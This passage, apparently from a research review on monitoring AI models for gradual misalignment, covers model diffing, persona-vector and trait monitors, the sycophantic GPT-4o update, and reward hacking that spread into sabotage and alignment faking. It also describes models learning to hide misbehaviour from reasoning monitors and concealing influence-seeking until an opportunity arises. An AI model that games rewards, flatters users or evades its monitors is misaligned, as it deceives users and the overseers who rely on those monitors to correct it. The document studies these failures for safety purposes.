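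Harmless changes accumulate along with the drift. In Gemma's chat model, for example, overall activation size grew, which raised the scores of shared features. If each release enlarged the activations by a harmless 2 per cent, then after 20 releases a feature whose role had never changed would score 0.66, outside the shared range. Rescaling the activations removes this effect, but it doesn't filter out features that developers strengthened on purpose. If each release noticeably changes 50 features for good reasons, a comparison across 20 releases could return up to 1,000 of them along with the one that reflects the drift.

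Chance variation can also accumulate across releases. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tune with a different random seed, the power-seeking reading differed by 16 per cent of the full shift. Suppose real drift adds 5 per cent of a full shift with every release, and chance moves the reading by 16 per cent in either direction. If each release continues training from the last, the chance movement grows with the square root of the number of releases, so the drift takes 41 releases to exceed twice the chance movement. If the developer trains every release afresh from the same base model, the chance movement stays at about 16 per cent, and the drift takes seven releases to exceed twice that.

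Industrial quality control has a standard tool for small persistent shifts, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses it to monitor the fairness of models on simulated data. The method subtracts a small allowance from each measured change, adds up what remains, and raises an alert when the total passes a limit:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + xₖ − a)

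Here xₖ is the change at version k and a is the allowance. If a feature grows by 5 per cent per release, with an allowance of 2 and a limit of 10, the total runs 3, 6, 9, 12 and triggers an alert at the fourth release. If a feature alternates between +3 and −3, the total never exceeds 1. In model diffing, this would separate features that keep moving one way from those that fluctuate. But a feature for tool use may also rise steadily as developers improve tool use, and a dictionary with 100,000 features would contain many such harmless trends.

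No single reference does everything, so a developer would need several:

| Reference | What the comparison brings out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | a sudden change | every small step looks shared |
| Fixed early version | change that has built up over many releases | harmless changes build up too, and feature directions may rotate |
| Matched version trained without one ingredient | the effect of that ingredient | needs an extra training run and a suspect |

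Kaplan recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model train it twice as a matched comparison, at the same size and settings, once with the questionable data and once without. He recommends this because even training on correct medical advice made his models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Old features in new situations

A feature can also drift by spreading to new situations without becoming stronger. For example, a feature for praise might activate at strength 5 on each of 1,000 correct answers from users and on none of 1,000 wrong ones. If it also activates at the same strength on ten of the wrong answers in the next version, its average over all the text rises by 1 per cent. If it also stops activating on ten of the correct answers, the average stays the same, although the model has begun to praise mistakes.

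A crosscoder can represent the ten new cases only by learning a separate feature for the later model. It may do so after a large shift, but a feature active on ten of 2,000 texts reduces the reconstruction error so little that training is unlikely to give it a place in the dictionary.

An SAE applied to each version separately records the ten activations, but they are easy to miss when features are ranked by average strength. Reviewers could divide the test text by situation and measure each feature in each part. In this example, the average on wrong answers would rise from 0 to 0.05, a small change that stands out because the starting value is zero. But someone must first think to separate right answers from wrong ones, which loses some of the appeal of model diffing, since it doesn't require anyone to list the expected changes beforehand.

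### Would a reader recognise the feature?

Labels can mislead in both directions. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice raised its power-seeking reading by about twice the further rise from harmful advice, yet the correct advice didn't make the model's answers more self-interested. If the two effects simply add up, a reviewer comparing the original model with one fine-tuned on 25 per cent harmful advice would have found a large rise in "power-seeking", with about nine-tenths of it coming from fine-tuning itself. Similarly, Anthropic's spiritual feature grew while spiritual behaviour fell.

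A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real change because its parts seem harmless. The sycophancy direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Llama had no close match in their crosscoder. The nearest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.38. If an update moved Llama's activations by 1 along the sycophancy direction, it would move them by only 0.38 along that feature's direction, and other features would account for the rest. To notice the change, a reviewer would have to see a pattern in several modest increases, none of them labelled sycophancy.

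### Tracking a trait named in advance

One response to these difficulties is to track a chosen trait instead of running an open search. Jiralerspong and Bricken obtained their sycophancy direction this way, using the persona vector method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that separates cases where the model shows a trait from cases where it doesn't. Researchers use these vectors to monitor, predict and reduce the character changes that fine-tuning causes.

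The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* is a close relative with seven traits, including power-seeking and sycophancy. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. They averaged the activations on either side, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1:

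d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The reading for version k is then the movement of the average activations h along d:

Δsₖ = (hₖ − h₀) · d

If every release moves the activations by 0.1 along a fixed direction d, the measured shift after 20 releases is 2.0. Measuring it doesn't require retraining a dictionary or choosing a cut-off between shared and exclusive features. The method assumes that d continues to represent the same trait, which researchers should check by extracting d again from later versions.

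The researchers tested the monitor on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings, then applied it to 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs on other data. The monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 per cent but raised false alarms on 25.5 per cent. Monitors built on a small SAE missed more than 30 per cent.

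The seven readings together were also better at distinguishing misalignment from generic change. The researchers trained one copy of each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and another on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the readings 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21 per cent as high. The pattern across traits therefore provided information that the overall distance did not.

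The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. These were also short runs on 1,000 examples each, so they show that such readings can track a quick change, but not whether they would stay reliable over years of releases. Reviewers would still need a crosscoder or diff-SAE to look for traits nobody had named.

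### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the model had started to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is an example of proxy-seeking, in which the model pursued users' approval instead of helping them.

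The review before release did not stop it. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

Dumas et al. suggest that model diffing might have caught the problem, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken. Neither team tested the idea, and outsiders can't, because OpenAI has not published the weights of the two versions. OpenAI's account of its review does not mention comparing the models' internals. The company later trained an SAE on GPT-4o for its study of misaligned personas, however, and could in principle repeat that analysis on the update.

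To be useful, such a diff would have had to show that features for praise, agreement or reassurance had become stronger in conversations where the user was mistaken, angry or about to do something rash. A general rise in warmth would not have been enough, since some testers already knew that the tone and style had changed and OpenAI was deliberately working on the model's personality. The diff would also have had to distinguish the rise from the effects of the memory and data changes. This would have been easier for OpenAI because it tests adjustments to training separately before combining them. If it had kept a variant without the new reward signal, comparing models with and without the signal would have isolated its effect, as in Kaplan's matched fine-tunes.

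A warning from the diff might not have changed the decision. OpenAI released the update despite a warning from its testers because users seemed to like it. Its new policy is to block a release over behaviour even when the evidence is qualitative or indirect, and a diff would be more useful under that policy than in April 2025.

The case also shows how hard it is to tell a sudden change from a slow one. OpenAI had already updated the model's personality several times. If each of those updates had made GPT-4o slightly more agreeable, a diff against the previous version would have shown only the final step. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that this happened, but a comparison with the first GPT-4o could have tested this.

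### Reward hacking that spreads

In an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a model learned to pursue a proxy by cheating on its rewards in the company's real coding environments. As Kaplan summarises the results, it then became misaligned on six evaluations, which included sabotage and pretending to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do those things. In 40 to 80 per cent of its misaligned responses, misaligned reasoning led to an aligned final answer.

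Outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes two ways of introducing the cheating. In one, the prompt explained how to cheat and told the model not to. In the other, the researchers trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the cheats, and then gave it ordinary instruction training. In both cases, they then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks where it could cheat.

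All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the method, and two of them did so from the documents alone. Broader misalignment followed less consistently. In the document setting, one run with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reached an overall misalignment rate of 12.8 per cent, but most of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65 per cent. The control for this model, trained in the same way but with the cheats disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment.

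These runs have most of what a test of drift detection needs: a series of checkpoints, measured rates of cheating and misalignment, and a control. The checkpoints are public, so others could train a crosscoder on the starting model, the cheating model and the control. Features that grew in both trained models would reflect ordinary effects of reinforcement learning, so the informative ones would be those that grew only in the cheating model. Even then, a feature for editing test files would merely confirm the cheating. To detect drift, the diff would have to show something that connects cheating in code with framing a colleague, preferably at a checkpoint where the tests for misalignment still looked normal.

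The crosscoder would have to read agent transcripts, including the model's reasoning, because misalignment survived in agent tasks after chat safety training and much of it was in the reasoning. The most interesting runs may be those in which the model worked on the problem honestly in its written reasoning and then cheated anyway, because a monitor reading that reasoning would find no sign of the cheating.

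Golechha and colleagues present behavioural results and analyses of written reasoning, so it remains open whether a crosscoder would find such a feature. In related comparisons, OpenAI's toxic persona feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on code, and *From Rebound to Remedy* tracked a "shortcut" direction during reinforcement learning. Both comparisons started from a feature or direction that the researchers already knew to look for, so neither shows that an open search would have succeeded.

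### Why influence-seeking is harder

For approval-seeking, developers have a released model that showed the trait and an earlier version to compare it with. The available examples of influence-seeking come from experiments that produced it, such as Kaplan's, where self-interest appeared as a side effect of training on bad medical advice. Christiano describes a different route, in which a model learns to seek influence because doing so helps it score well over a long period of training. Such a model might represent the trait quite differently from the models in these experiments.

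This matters because monitors need examples to calibrate on. When calibrated without any of the harmful-advice data, the seven-trait monitor missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Also removing the extreme-sports data, the one remaining set that had made every model clearly misaligned, raised this to 68 per cent. A developer who has never seen a confirmed case of influence-seeking is closer to the second situation.

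The readings also do not cleanly isolate individual traits. A single axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation in how the seven traits moved, and it combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. The researchers caution that the traits work as joint coordinates, not separate measurements. A higher power-seeking reading may therefore mean only that a model has shifted toward misalignment in general.

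Any comparison also needs a reference model that lacks the trait. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the earliest version a developer kept has an influence-seeking tendency of 0.80 and the latest has 0.85. The diff shows a change of only 0.05, which looks reassuring even though the tendency is strong in both versions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports a related failure, in which a monitor calibrated on clean starting models could not detect misalignment in runs that started from an already misaligned model. Recalibrating the monitor did not restore comparable reliability. Comparing against the base model may not help either, since pretraining text contains many characters who seek power.

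Influence-seeking also differs from flattery in that a model has a reason to hide it. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training penalised a model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning caught it misbehaving. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing innocent-looking reasoning. The experiment was on written reasoning, but it suggests that activations could be affected by the same pressure. If developers used a diff to find a worrying feature and then trained the model until the feature disappeared, they might remove the disposition or only change how the model represents it.

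Drift could go undetected even if the model did not disguise its activations. An influence-seeking policy could behave and compute much like a harmless one until it had a real opportunity, just as a sleeper agent behaves normally without its trigger. The test text would then not bring out the trait, however sensitive the method. In Kaplan's experiments, misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2 per cent of replies, so his results concern an inclination that reasoning happened to suppress and are little evidence about one that a model conceals on purpose.

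### Loss of control without a change in any model

Humans might lose some control without any model drifting. A firm could hand over its hiring, purchasing and investment to the same unchanged model year after year, and a diff of that model against itself would be empty. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and participation. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If firms replaced workers with cheaper AI systems, people would lose income and bargaining power, and states funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge might lose to those that didn't. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and the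 paper argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient to prevent it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this scenario with a mechanism-based critique.
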